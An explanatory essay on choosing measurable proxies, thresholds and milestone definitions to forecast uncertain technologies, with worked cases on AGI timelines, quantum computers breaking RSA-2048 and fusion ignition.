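# Choosing measurable proxies to date uncertain technological milestones

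## Why forecasters date a milestone by something they can measure

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technical capability will exist, or how good it will be by a given year. Much of it concerns technologies that already exist and keep improving, such as aircraft that get faster or lamps that give more light per watt. It is harder to forecast events that have never happened, such as the first fusion plant to sell electricity at a profit, or the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a computer program that can do any intellectual job a person can. The event a forecaster wants to date is called the milestone.

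An unprecedented milestone such as AGI has no record to extrapolate. Forecasters can extend the trend in the speed of the fastest aircraft because it has a value for every year since the Wright brothers, but the answer to "does AGI exist yet?" has been no every year. They therefore choose a proxy, a quantity that has a record and should change as the milestone comes nearer, and work out when it will reach a particular level. Joseph Martino, a US Air Force officer who was then finishing a book on forecasting, gave the general rule in a radio interview, The Future Of's *How Forecasters Forecast*: a rational forecaster has to assume either that a historical pattern will repeat itself or that a current pattern will continue. Forecasters can't make either assumption about an unprecedented event until they tie it to something that has a pattern.

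### The four parts of a proxy forecast

Suppose an airline wants to know when it will be able to fly passengers from London to New York on battery power alone. The case and all its figures are invented.

The airline's forecaster uses the energy stored per kilogram of the best aircraft battery, in watt-hours, as the proxy. That figure rose from 125 in 2010 to 250 in 2025, and the forecaster assumes this trend of doubling every 15 years will continue. The threshold, the value of the proxy that stands for the milestone, is 1,000 watt-hours per kilogram, which the airline's engineers calculate an airliner needs to make the crossing with a safe reserve. Going from 250 to 1,000 takes two doublings, or 30 years, so the forecast is 2055.

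The fourth part is the linking assumption, the claim that the flight will take place when batteries reach 1,000 watt-hours per kilogram. It is easy to leave out because, unlike the other parts, it supplies no number, so forecasters can calculate a date without stating it. But a battery that stores that much energy might wear out after fifty flights, regulators might take ten years to certify the aircraft, or airlines might choose synthetic fuel instead. In each case, the battery forecast and the engineers' threshold could both be right, and the flight still would not take place in 2055.

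The airline calculates its threshold from lift and weight. When nobody can do such a calculation, forecasters base the threshold on a reference point, called an anchor. In AI, they have often used the computing power of the human brain.

The word "anchor" can cause confusion, because psychologists use "anchoring" for a bias. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for groups that started from 10 and 45 for groups that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Anchoring in this sense means adjusting too little from a starting number, even one that everyone knows is random.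 A forecaster, by contrast, chooses an anchor for a reason that others can examine. Even so, a forecaster who starts from the brain may well show the same bias by adjusting too little for the differences between brains and computers.

### What the practice is good for

A reader who finds 2055 absurd has to say which part of the estimate is wrong. One engineer thinks that batteries will double only every 20 years, and gets 2065. Another accepts the trend but thinks that the aircraft needs 2,000 watt-hours per kilogram, and gets 2070. A lawyer accepts both numbers but adds ten years for certification, and also gets 2065. If the three had given only years, the first engineer and the lawyer would have seemed to agree, though they disagree about how fast batteries will improve and how long certification will take. Because they stated their assumptions, each can recompute the others' dates and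 knows what evidence would resolve their disagreements.

Forecasters can also use new measurements to update the date. On the airline's trend, the best battery should store about 315 watt-hours per kilogram in 2030. If it stores 400, the date moves to about 2050, even with the doubling time unchanged.

Martino called such methods rational for much the same reasons: the forecaster can explain how they use historical data, and anyone willing to learn them can repeat the analysis. A current example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the research group AI Futures Project, which estimates, among other things, when AI will be able to do all the coding work of a leading AI company. Its main proxy is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The group argues that an explicit model makes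 the reasoning visible, lets readers replace the group's guesses with their own, and is easier to update with new data. The group's best guess is that quantitative extrapolation also has a better record than intuition alone.

Between April and December 2025, the group moved its median date for full coding automation about three to five years later. Because its model was explicit, the group could trace the causes of the shift. Openness to new data is a real merit of the method, but the group attributed most of this shift to a change in how it modelled the way AI speeds up AI research, and less to new evidence about AI systems.

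### The standing danger

The trend is usually the best-documented part of a proxy forecast. It has data points, a fitted line and often a margin of error, so readers who trust the line can easily come to trust the date too. But the date depends just as much on the link between the proxy and the milestone, for which there may be no data.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes this point through an imagined conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec expected supercomputers to perform ten trillion operations per second by then, which was his estimate of the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In Yudkowsky's account, the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, the state of knowledge about how to build minds, and the amount of computing power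 that AGI requires at each state of knowledge. Only the first can go on a graph. He adds a joke law by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to compute the date, because nobody knows today's minimum.

The imagined Moravec replies, as real forecasters do, that he may be off by a factor of ten in one figure or another, but that the trend is so fast that even two such errors would shift the date by only about seven years. He is right about errors in the two figures, but he does not allow for the possibility that a computer of the right speed does nothing of interest without the right knowledge.

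Yudkowsky concludes that ignorance of any one factor is enough to invalidate the whole prediction. That seems too strong as a general rule, because ignorance comes in degrees, and in the airline's case physics explains much of the link. His argument is strongest where nobody can say why reaching the threshold should bring about the milestone. Opinions differ even on Moravec, whom the AI Futures Project counts among the early forecasters whose predictions hold up well against what their contemporaries would probably have said. Yet the group's own model also combines measurement with guesswork, since it starts from a measured trend in time horizons and the group then has to guess which time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding.

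A second finding in Tversky and Kahneman suggests why the danger persists. In one experiment, most subjects preferred betting that they would draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance. People overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, and a date based on a proxy requires several likely assumptions to hold. If the trend, the threshold and the link each have an independent 80% chance of being about right, there is a 51% chance that all three are.

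### The alternatives

Forecasters can instead ask experts for a date. Martino described the Delphi method, in which a director questions a panel of experts by anonymous questionnaire, returns a summary of their dates and reasons, and asks again, so that neither prestige nor persistence decides the result. For AGI, forecasters usually rely on large surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, describes how unsteady the answers are. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median of 2060 for machines that outperform humans at every task, while the 2023 survey gave 2047. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116, 69 years later for what sounds like a similar event. Experts know the technology, but none of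 them has a track record on AGI, so nobody can tell whose judgement to trust.

Another alternative is to use base rates, meaning how long comparable technologies took and how often such efforts succeed, but it is hard to decide which technologies are comparable. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried four classes of precedent for AGI. One was a list of 11 major scientific and technological achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. Another was notable mathematical conjectures, of which about one in 170 is resolved in a given year of research. The conjectures had the best data of the four classes, but he judged them the least informative because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Across all four classes, his estimates and bounds for the chance of success in the first year of effort ranged from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50.

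Davidson used these precedents to build a more formal method, which at first seems to need no proxy. He asks what someone should believe about AGI if they have been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and have heard only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI does not yet exist. He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance that the next trial succeeds after N failures is 1/(N + 2). Counting each year as a trial gives 64 failures by 2020 and a chance of 1/66 for the next year. The chance of failing in all of the following 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 0.8, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

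Davidson rejects this figure because the rule starts from even odds of success in the first year of research, which implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first decade. He instead uses a first-year probability drawn from his precedents, with 1/300 as the central value. After 64 failures, the yearly chance is then 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 4%. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, meaning a starting estimate that uses a little outside knowledge and that further evidence can revise.

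Forecasters can also count things other than years. Progress might depend on how much research people do or how much computation they use. Both have grown quickly, so more "trials" fit into the same 16 years. Davidson ran the calculation for each.

| What the model counts | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
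| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

*Chance of AGI by 2036, from Davidson.*

The central estimate nearly quadruples between the first row and the last, partly because Davidson gives more weight to a late start when he counts computation. With his correction, the arbitrary choice between counting in years and counting in months no longer affects the result, because the first-trial probability shrinks to match, but the choice between years and computation as proxies still does. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation that AI research uses, but he counts the largest amount used to develop any single system because it is easier to measure. He found no direct figure for the growth in the number of researchers, so he used the growth in published papers. His overall estimate of 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%, averages over the different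 measures with weights he set by intuition.

By design, the method also leaves out any evidence about how close AI has come to the goal. Forecasters who have such evidence will want to use it, and that usually means going back to a measured trend.

Sarma and colleagues sort the quantitative methods for dating AGI into expert surveys, crowd forecasts, models based on computing power, and extrapolation of empirical trends, the last two of which are proxy forecasts. They find the computing models weakest at the step from a brain's worth of computation to AGI, which is "assumed rather than demonstrated". They credit trend extrapolation with using observable data, such as the computation used to train leading AI models, which has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and with offering several trends that can be checked against one another. But they note that it assumes trends will continue,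 that developers may target the measure once it matters, and that the relation between the metrics and general intelligence is unclear. Crowd forecasts also depend on measurement, because a forecasting platform has to write down a checkable criterion for "AGI", and that criterion tends to be narrower and easier to meet than the idea.

The review favours using several imperfect signals over relying on any single one, and describes it as somewhat reassuring that surveys, crowds and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates. It is hard to say how reassuring this is, because the people who answer surveys and bet on forecasting platforms have presumably seen the same graphs of computing power and benchmark scores that the modellers extrapolate. An error in reading those graphs could shift the dates from all three methods together.

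## Defining the milestone and choosing what to measure

The airline in the battery example has yet to define its milestone. A test pilot might cross the Atlantic with one colleague on board ten years before any airline sells a ticket, and the first scheduled service might stop in Iceland to recharge. The airline has to decide whether either would count, which it can't do from battery data. A good definition lets someone with no stake in the forecast tell, on any given day, whether the milestone has happened. It makes sense to choose a proxy only after the milestone has been defined this way.

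### How much a definition can move a date

The choice of definition can move the date of AGI by decades. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use, from systems that do most economically valuable work to systems that change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also point out that a capability may exist inside one company well before people use it widely, and that its effects on the economy may come later still. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. According to the newsletter thezvi, people in current debates about AI "timelines" may also mean the time until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, or until everyone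 is dead.

The forecasting website Metaculus has two easily confused questions. In autumn 2026, its median date for the first "weakly general AI system" was September 2027, and its median for the "first general AI system" was November 2030. About 1,800 people had forecast the first and 1,900 the second. If the two groups are mostly the same people, as seems likely, the three-year gap comes mainly from the questions' different criteria.

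An early version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, lists four tests that a single system must pass. One is a Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell the machine from a person. The system must also score 90% on sentences whose pronouns can be understood only with common sense, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

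The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio. The system must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% on a broad set of expert questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces this question on a rival platform.

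When a definition combines several tests, the date of the milestone depends on the last test to be passed. If one test is to assemble a model car, "general AI" could arrive years after machines had taken over most office work. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the Metaculus definition may be too strict, because robotics lags behind, and is also too loose, because it doesn't test for long projects or new scientific ideas. A system could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

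The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition closer to those jobs. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) gave 2047. A footnote describes the test as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

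The 2050 date is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Before asking for the year, the institute asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80%. Someone with the median views would therefore see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065, the panel's 75% date (three-quarters of 80%). If the probability rises evenly between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

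AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) provides the best evidence that wording alone matters, because AI researchers from the same population were given two different definitions. Some dated "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others dated "full automation of labor", which exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% dates were 2047 and 2116, respectively.

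An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time needed for economic deployment, but the respondents had to say when machines could be built, not when anyone would use them. Perhaps people imagine tasks one at a time but picture replacing a whole surgeon when they think about occupations. Whatever the explanation, the 69-year gap casts doubt on both answers, since at least one of them can't reflect a settled view about the technology.

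The survey's 2026 edition narrowed the gap to 56 years. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the 50% dates were 2042 and 2098 and that the survey team could not fully explain the difference. The surveyed researchers answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before publication, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

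| Milestone | What has to happen | Median or 50% date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One system passes four set tests, including an Atari game | September 2027 | Metaculus |
| First general AI system | One system passes four harder tests, including building a model car | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Portfolio, on the 2026 edition |
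| AGI | A system beats 90th-percentile professionals at affordable cost | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could be built to do any occupation | 2098 | Portfolio, on the 2026 edition |

Definitions don't account for the whole spread in AGI forecasts, because different people also answered at different times. 80,000 Hours cites 33 superforecasters who used the Metaculus definition in 2022 and gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. At the other extreme, Johnson reports that four academics at the University of California San Diego argue AGI has already arrived.

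One remedy is to compare only forecasts that share a definition. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, does this by following researchers whose forecasts all roughly fit "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". Another is to treat the difference between answers to different wordings as part of the uncertainty. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and suggests reporting that experts see a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range represents the uncertainty better than either median, though combining the answers does not resolve the contradiction between them.

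### Making a vague prediction checkable

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, a level it often calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to work out what would prove the prediction wrong.

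Nobody can observe whether a machine is as clever as a Nobel laureate, so the post restates that description as work the machine could take over. Powerful AI should be able to do AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as the field would advance with human labour. It should also be able to do nearly all the remote scientific work of most individual companies or laboratories in the relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

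There might be enough computing power to automate any one company but not all of them at once, so the post requires only enough to automate any one. It was also unclear whether Anthropic meant the first system that deserved the name or a typical one, and how sure it was, since some statements used "we expect" and others "could". The author thought the fairest reading was a probability of about 50%, and put his own at about 6%.

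He then said the prediction will have failed if AIs obviously can't do any of the three kinds of work by the start of July 2027. If they can automate AI research but little else by then, the prediction will be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. That outcome is quite possible. In autumn 2026, thezvi reported that the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could take over AI research, at some point in 2027. The group gave only a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

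According to the post, employees of an AI company would probably know if AI had taken over their research, but outsiders might not find out for months if the company kept its best system to itself. To test Anthropic's prediction before 2027, the author worked backwards to what should be true in March, June and September 2026 if the prediction was right.

### When the proxy becomes the definition

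Defining the milestone as a score avoids that work, but the milestone's name can then overstate what the score shows. Metaculus chose its tests partly to tie the definition to established benchmarks, which makes sense for a website that has to decide who forecast correctly. The version of its question with the Atari game asked about "the first Artificial General Intelligence system", but the platform now calls that milestone "weakly general AI". A forecaster who used the original title would have made a much larger claim with the same numbers.

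It is a mistake to define a milestone by its proxy. Suppose a forecaster says that AGI will arrive when a system scores 90% on some exam, and then defines AGI as that score. The assumption linking the score to AGI is now true by definition, so the forecast looks more certain. But the reader still thinks of AGI as a machine that can do any intellectual job, and so has to assume, without knowing it, that a system scoring 90% is such a machine.

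The Turing test shows how a proxy can mislead. For decades, researchers regarded passing it as a strong sign of AGI. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. Anyone who had defined AGI as passing a short Turing test would have had to conclude it had arrived, even though leading language models of that period still made mistakes that few people would, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry".

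A more elaborate test can lead to the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe an attempt by Dan Hendrycks and others to measure AI against ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory, where 100% represents a well-educated adult. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 57%. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2029. But the total score hides serious weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory, and these may not improve as fast as the average.

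A simple check is to describe the milestone without mentioning the proxy, then ask whether the proxy could reach the threshold without the milestone happening. If a forecaster can't imagine that, he has probably defined one in terms of the other. In the airline's case, a battery could store enough energy but wear out after fifty flights.

### What makes a quantity worth tracking

In engineering, a figure of merit is a number that expresses how well a device does its job. Martino's textbook *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making* (1993) and Koh and Magee's *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2006) both explain how to choose one for forecasting.

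A figure of merit should measure what the device does for its user. A lamp's user wants light for as little electricity as possible, so lumens per watt is a good candidate. Filament temperature is a poor one, even though hotter filaments gave more light per watt for many years.

Lumens per watt also remains usable when the technique changes. It applies equally to filament bulbs, fluorescent tubes and LEDs, whereas LEDs have no filament temperature to measure. Koh and Magee used measures of this kind to track how well people could store, transmit and process information over about a century. For example, they measured storage by the amount of information per unit of volume and per dollar, so they could put punched cards, magnetic tape and hard disks in one series. Progress in each technique levels off, but a new technique often takes over before the overall trend levels off. The triple product,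 which multiplies the density, temperature and confinement time of the fuel, is a comparable measure for fusion.

The record should be long and consistent. Martino warns against mixing stages of development. If the early points in a series are laboratory prototypes and the later ones are products in shops, the series will understate progress, because technology reaches shops some years after it is prototyped.

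Finally, the quantity should have room to grow. No lamp can give more than 683 lumens per watt, and a white-light lamp can't come close to that, so a forecaster who extends the past trend far enough will predict an impossible lamp. Test scores have the same problem because they can't exceed 100%. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, which leaves little time to establish a trend. The time horizon, for example, which is the length of task that an AI can complete, has no upper limit in principle, though researchers may run out of prepared tasks.

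### Inputs, performance and effects

Most candidate proxies measure what goes into a technology, how well it performs, or what it does to the world.

Inputs include spending, the number of researchers and the computation used to train an AI. They often have the longest records, and companies plan them years ahead, so forecasters can sometimes estimate the next few values from construction permits and chip orders. But inputs have the weakest connection to function, since two laboratories can spend the same amount and build very different machines. Sarma and colleagues call input thresholds observable but crude, and add that companies may keep the figures secret or stay just below a threshold once a regulator uses it. Inputs are most useful when there is independent evidence of how an extra unit affects performance, as there is for computation and some AI test results.

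Performance measures include test scores, device error rates and the energy stored in a battery. They reflect function more directly than inputs do, and they capture progress from clever ideas as well as from money. Their weakness is that a test differs from the work it represents. Developers may train on the test questions or similar ones, and tests usually have clearer instructions than jobs and are quicker to grade. Measured performance can therefore rise much faster than usefulness.

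Effects include revenue, productivity and employment. If the milestone is an economic change, an effect may be the only measure anyone will accept as proof. But effects arrive late, as they did when factories adopted electricity, and they have other causes. An AI company's revenue might rise because its models are better, because it raised its prices, or because customers have only just heard of it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the lag may be shorter for software, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

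Some figures measure activity, though they appear to measure effects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code. Redwood Research objects in a post that the share of code written by AI has no clear relation to how much more useful work gets done. At the time of the post, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to their projects, yet the staff estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster. A direct estimate of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, would be closer to what matters but is harder to obtain.

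The best measure depends on how the milestone is defined. A performance measure usually fits best when the milestone is the first machine with a given ability, but it may give a date decades too early when the milestone is a change in the labour market. Input measures help most when the milestone is so far away that performance is still close to zero, but this is also when the assumption linking inputs to the milestone is hardest to test.

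### A worked case: when will a quantum computer break RSA-2048?

RSA encryption protects much of the world's internet traffic. To break a key of the common 2,048-bit size, an attacker has to find the two prime numbers that multiply to make a 617-digit number. Ordinary computers can't do this in any useful time. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could, if anyone built one large and reliable enough.

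This milestone is much easier to define than AGI. RSA Laboratories once offered a prize for factoring a particular number of this size, also called RSA-2048, and nobody has published its factors. Anyone who claimed to have found them could prove it with one multiplication. The forecaster should still specify how long the machine may take, and whether the date is for the first success or the first public one, since an intelligence agency that succeeded might keep quiet. Suppose the definition is the first public factoring of RSA-2048 by a quantum computer in under a week.

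The largest number factored seems the natural proxy because it measures the task itself, but the date it gives depends on which factorings count. Researchers used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001 and reported factoring 21 in 2012. Since 15 has four bits and 21 has five, the record grew by one bit in 11 years. At that rate, a quantum computer would not factor RSA-2048 for more than 22,000 years. Other teams have announced quantum factorings of far larger numbers, including some with 2,048 bits, and counting those would put the milestone close or already in the past.

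In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) explain the discrepancy. They matched the published records using the equipment in the title. The dog had learned to bark three times, which gives a factor of both 15 and 21. They argue that experimenters chose numbers that were easy to factor or used their knowledge of the answer to simplify the calculation. For instance, when a number's two factors are nearly equal, they lie close to its square root. The square root of 10,403 is just under 102, and 102² − 10,403 = 1, so the factors are 102 − 1 and 102 + 1, or 101 and 103. The same method works without a quantum computer on a 2,048-bit number whose factors are nearly equal. Gutmann and Neuhaus want future claims to use random numbers whose factors the experimenters don't know.

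The factoring record is a bad proxy because it could stay flat while quantum computers improve. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, argued in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (2025) that a circuit that factors 21 without using the answer in advance needs more than 100 times as many of the error-prone operations as one for 15. Even a much better machine might therefore set no new record until it can correct errors. The record could then jump from tiny numbers to large ones in a few years, with little warning from the earlier results.

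The number of **physical qubits**, the basic units of a quantum computer, has a longer and smoother record. Companies announce it for each new machine, and some machines have more than 1,000. But like an input measure, it counts components without measuring how often they fail. In 2023, IBM unveiled one processor with 1,121 qubits and another with 133. It then built its leading systems around the smaller one, which made fewer errors.

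Error rates matter because engineers have to combine many unreliable physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. A standard approximation for the surface code, a common way of doing this, gives the logical error rate per cycle as

0.1 × (p / 0.01)^((d + 1) / 2),

where p is the physical error rate, 0.01 is the rate above which correction stops working, and d is the size of the code. Each logical qubit takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits. A large factoring calculation might need an error rate of about one in 10¹⁵. If p is 0.1%, d has to be 27, and a logical qubit takes 1,457 physical ones. If p is 0.5%, d has to be 93, and it takes 17,297. If p is 2%, adding qubits makes the result worse. A million qubits could therefore represent almost 700 logical qubits, fewer than 60, or none.

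**Logical qubits** come closest to measuring function. They are what the algorithm uses, and they apply to machines built from superconducting circuits, trapped ions or single atoms. But their record is short, and people count them differently. *Logical quantum processor based on reconfigurable atom arrays* (Bluvstein et al., 2023) reported calculations with 48 logical qubits, encoded so that the researchers could detect errors and discard the affected runs. A year later, Google's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reported one logical qubit, built from 101 physical qubits. It was still a major advance, because it corrected errors as it ran and became more reliable as the team made the code larger. It failed about once in 700 cycles, far more often than once in 10¹⁵. A series that recorded only the number of logical qubits would fall from 48 to one despite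 this advance, so each point needs an error rate beside it.

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, combined the number of physical qubits and their error rate into one index, the "generalized logical qubit". The index can take values below one, so they could include machines too small to hold a single logical qubit and get a usable record. They extended the trend for superconducting machines and estimated less than a 5% chance that a device able to factor RSA-2048 would exist before 2039. They called their assumptions generally optimistic, since both the number of qubits and their quality had to keep improving exponentially. Their 2039 date is therefore an early limit rather than a best guess, which readers can easily miss when someone quotes only the year.

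Even a perfect hardware forecast would not have been enough, because the requirement changed too. In 2012, researchers thought that breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) reduced this estimate to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*, and Gidney (2025) reduced it to less than a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, with the same assumptions about error rates and speed. A 20-fold fall in six years means the requirement halved about every 17 months.

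A hypothetical hardware trend shows how the qubit requirement affects the date. If the best machine had 1,000 sufficiently good qubits in 2025 and the number doubled every two years, it would reach one million in about 2045 and 20 million in about 2054. Lowering the requirement from 20 million to one million would therefore make the date about nine years earlier with the same hardware trend.

Gidney's estimate requires fewer qubits partly because it lets the machine run longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and one million qubits for a week is 168 million. The lower qubit count fits the one-week definition above, but a forecaster who had defined the milestone as breaking a key within a day could not simply adopt it.

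Gidney wrote in 2025 that he struggled to see how to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten under the same assumptions. In February 2026, the start-up Iceberg Quantum published an estimate of under 100,000 physical qubits in *The Pinnacle Architecture*. The paper kept the 0.1% error rate but used codes that pack logical qubits more densely and need connections between distant physical qubits. On the invented trend, that would bring the date forward to about 2038, but only for machines with those connections, which are harder to build than the simple grid Gidney assumed.

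The most informative proxy for this milestone is therefore the number of logical qubits that a machine can run at the required error rate, compared with the latest estimate of how many the calculation needs. For now, forecasters have to estimate most of these logical qubit counts from physical qubits and their error rates, as Sevilla and Riedel did. Their 2039 limit needs updating because they calculated it before the published requirement fell from 20 million physical qubits to one million or fewer.

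## Setting the level that stands for the milestone

Once forecasters have chosen a proxy, they have to decide what value of it would be enough. The airline's engineers calculated their figure of 1,000 watt-hours per kilogram. They could instead have used the energy density of jet fuel, which already powers planes on the route. Jet fuel holds about 12,000 watt-hours per kilogram, and on the airline's trend batteries would reach that level in about 2109, more than 50 years after the engineers' date. They could also have asked an experienced aircraft designer for a figure.

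A threshold can come from a physical or engineering requirement, an existing system that does the job, or judgement. Other engineers can check a calculated requirement. An existing system proves that the job can be done at that level, but it may overstate what the job needs. For example, a battery doesn't have to match kerosene's energy density, because electric motors waste much less energy than jet engines. Judgement can draw on everything a person knows about the milestone, but others can't easily check it. A forecaster who already knows the trend can also see what date each threshold would give before choosing one.

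### A calculated requirement: fusion

A fusion plant would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The easiest fuel is an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At the temperatures fusion needs, the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, and it loses heat quickly. In 1955, the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense a plasma must be, and how long it must hold its heat, for a reactor to produce useful power. Physicists now use a version of his condition for ignition, which requires fusion to heat the plasma at least as fast as it cools.

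Suppose that each cubic metre of plasma holds n nuclei at temperature T, and that τ, the confinement time, measures how slowly heat escapes. The plasma then loses energy at a rate of 3nT/τ. Each fusion reaction leaves an amount of energy E in the plasma, about a fifth of what it releases, and a neutron carries off the rest. The heating rate is (n²/4) × R × E, where R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. Setting the heating at least equal to the loss and rearranging gives

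n × T × τ ≥ 12T² / (R × E).

The left-hand side is the triple product. The right-hand side is smallest at about 160 million degrees Celsius, where the triple product has to reach roughly 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. This number can be found without building a working reactor, and it applies to any magnetic machine that burns this fuel.

*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criterion* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2022) compiles the published results of decades of experiments. From the late 1960s to the 1990s, the best tokamaks, which hold the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field, raised the triple product by a factor of thousands, doubling it roughly every two years. In the 1990s, the Japanese machine JT-60U reached about 1.5 × 10²¹, half of what ignition requires. One more doubling at that rate would have brought a tokamak to ignition around 2000, but none had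 ignited more than two decades later. The next big step required a much larger machine, the international tokamak ITER, which under its 2024 schedule will not burn deuterium and tritium until 2039.

Laser fusion was the first approach to meet the Lawson criterion for ignition. The National Ignition Facility in California compresses a tiny fuel capsule with lasers, and physicists apply a modified form of the criterion to this method. A shot in August 2021 met the criterion but released less energy than the lasers delivered. In December 2022, another shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, making it the first controlled fusion experiment to produce more energy than reached the target.

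That result did not show when a power plant would arrive, because the calculation covers only the fuel. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2.05 megajoules. If a plant turned 40% of its fusion energy into electricity, it would need about 750 megajoules of fusion per shot to run those lasers, over 350 times the energy they delivered, leaving no electricity to sell. More efficient lasers would reduce that figure, but a plant would also have to fire several times a second, while the facility manages about one shot a day. It would also need cheap fuel capsules, a way to produce tritium, and walls that survive years of neutron damage. Wurzel and Hsu warn that the Lawson criterion is only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion design becomes commercially viable.

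A forecaster could have been right about the physics and the measurements and still been unable to date commercial fusion. Most designs need ignition or something close to it, so checking for ignition helps a forecaster tell when a commercial plant can't yet exist. To predict when one will exist, the forecaster would need a threshold for the whole plant, including its cost. Better methods can also lower engineering requirements, as they did for the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048.

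### Borrowing a threshold from the brain

Intelligence has no known threshold like the Lawson criterion for fusion. AI forecasters have therefore tried to estimate how much computation the human brain performs, since it is the only system known to have general intelligence.

Moravec started from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose processing researchers understood best. He compared its work with that of computer-vision programs and scaled the result up to the whole brain. This gave ten trillion (10¹³) operations per second, the figure he used in his 2010 forecast. In 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the figure 2,000 times higher, at 2 × 10¹⁶, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023.

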